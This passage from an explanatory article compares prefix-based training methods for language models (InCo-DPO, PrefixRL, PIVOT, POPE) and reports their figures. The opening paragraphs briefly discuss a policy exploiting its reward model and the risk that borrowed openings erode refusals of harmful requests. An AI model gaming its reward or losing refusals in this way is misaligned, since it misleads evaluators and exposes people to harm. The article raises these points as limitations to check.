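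The benchmarks use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge instead of ArmoRM, so their results show that the policy didn't merely learn to exploit ArmoRM. But automated judges share many preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo may also rate an invented story above a disclaimer. The Arena-Hard scores also don't correct for length.

Nobody measured the effect on safety, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Models usually refuse in their first few words, and InCo-DPO replaces those words with Qwen's. Qwen presumably refuses most dangerous requests, so its openings would often lead to refusals too. But where Qwen is more permissive than the policy, the policy would train on answers to requests it would otherwise have refused. One could check this by comparing how often the policy refuses harmful and harmless requests before and after training.

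### Borrowed openings in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train models to reason have since used prefixes for a different purpose, to help a policy learn from problems it never solves on its own. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so there is no reward model to mislead. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the policy learns nothing. A prefix can take the policy past the hardest step. If it raises the success rate from zero to 30%, then 94% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures, and the policy can learn from those groups.

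In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 maths problems that a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution per problem, then made three prefixes from each solution by cutting it at random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The policy trained on the problems both with and without these prefixes. No gradient came from the prefix tokens, so the policy was not trained to copy them.

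PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the strongest alternative with about half the computation, including the computation used to find the correct solutions. That alternative was supervised fine-tuning on the solutions followed by reinforcement learning. With equal computation, PrefixRL solved 45 percentage points more of the training problems when given no prefix. Prefixes written by Qwen3-4B, a model from another family, worked about as well as the policy's own.

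The policy also improved on the original problems when it trained only on problems with prefixes. Simple imitation doesn't seem to explain this. On one problem, over half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the policy used that theorem in about 90% of its continuations. During training it gradually replaced the theorem with another approach that it had initially used less than 2% of the time. Its answers without a prefix changed in the same way.

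These results support the idea that a policy can learn from finishing text it would rarely begin. They don't directly test InCo-DPO, whose prefixes are a few tokens long and set the style or direction of an answer. PrefixRL's prefixes contain much of a verified solution, and success on hard problems stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step.

*PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where prefixes alone didn't help. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Survo, a number puzzle, using examples it almost never solved. Two of every eight attempts began with up to 4,096 tokens from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The table shows how well the policy solved puzzles on its own after training.

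| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes as context only | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Correct prefixes as context only | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Prefixes also used as training targets | 59.05 | 94.20 |

In the last row, the policy also learned to match the stronger model's probabilities for each prefix token. Yang and colleagues conclude that learning to continue from a prefix doesn't necessarily teach a policy to make the decisions in it. The same concern would apply to InCo-DPO if both responses in a pair share a prefix, because DPO then doesn't train the policy to write that prefix. But Gemma could already answer most of its prompts, so learning the prefix mattered less.

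The prefix-only method in these runs is *POPE* (2026), whose own experiments did find that the policy improved on problems without a prefix. In the PIVOT experiments, POPE scored 22.1% on hard maths problems, slightly above the 20.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but it did worse on two sets of competition problems. How the attempts are compared may explain some of the difference from PrefixRL. The Survo runs compared attempts with and without a prefix in the same group of eight, so when only the two with prefixes succeeded, training made all six unaided attempts less likely. PrefixRL treats a problem with a prefix as a separate problem and compares its attempts only with each other.

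Yang and colleagues also got better results when the policy wrote the opening. The policy wrote the first 512 tokens, the stronger model continued for up to 4,096 tokens, and the policy finished. On Minesweeper puzzles, accuracy was 19.3%, compared with 14.8% when the stronger model went first. Replacing only the policy's 512-token opening with one by the stronger model lowered accuracy substantially. Yang and colleagues think the policy learns more easily from help that builds on its own attempt, including its mistakes. InCo-DPO uses the reverse order, but the responses here were long stretches of reasoning that the policy also trained on directly. Nobody has compared the two orders for ordinary chat responses.
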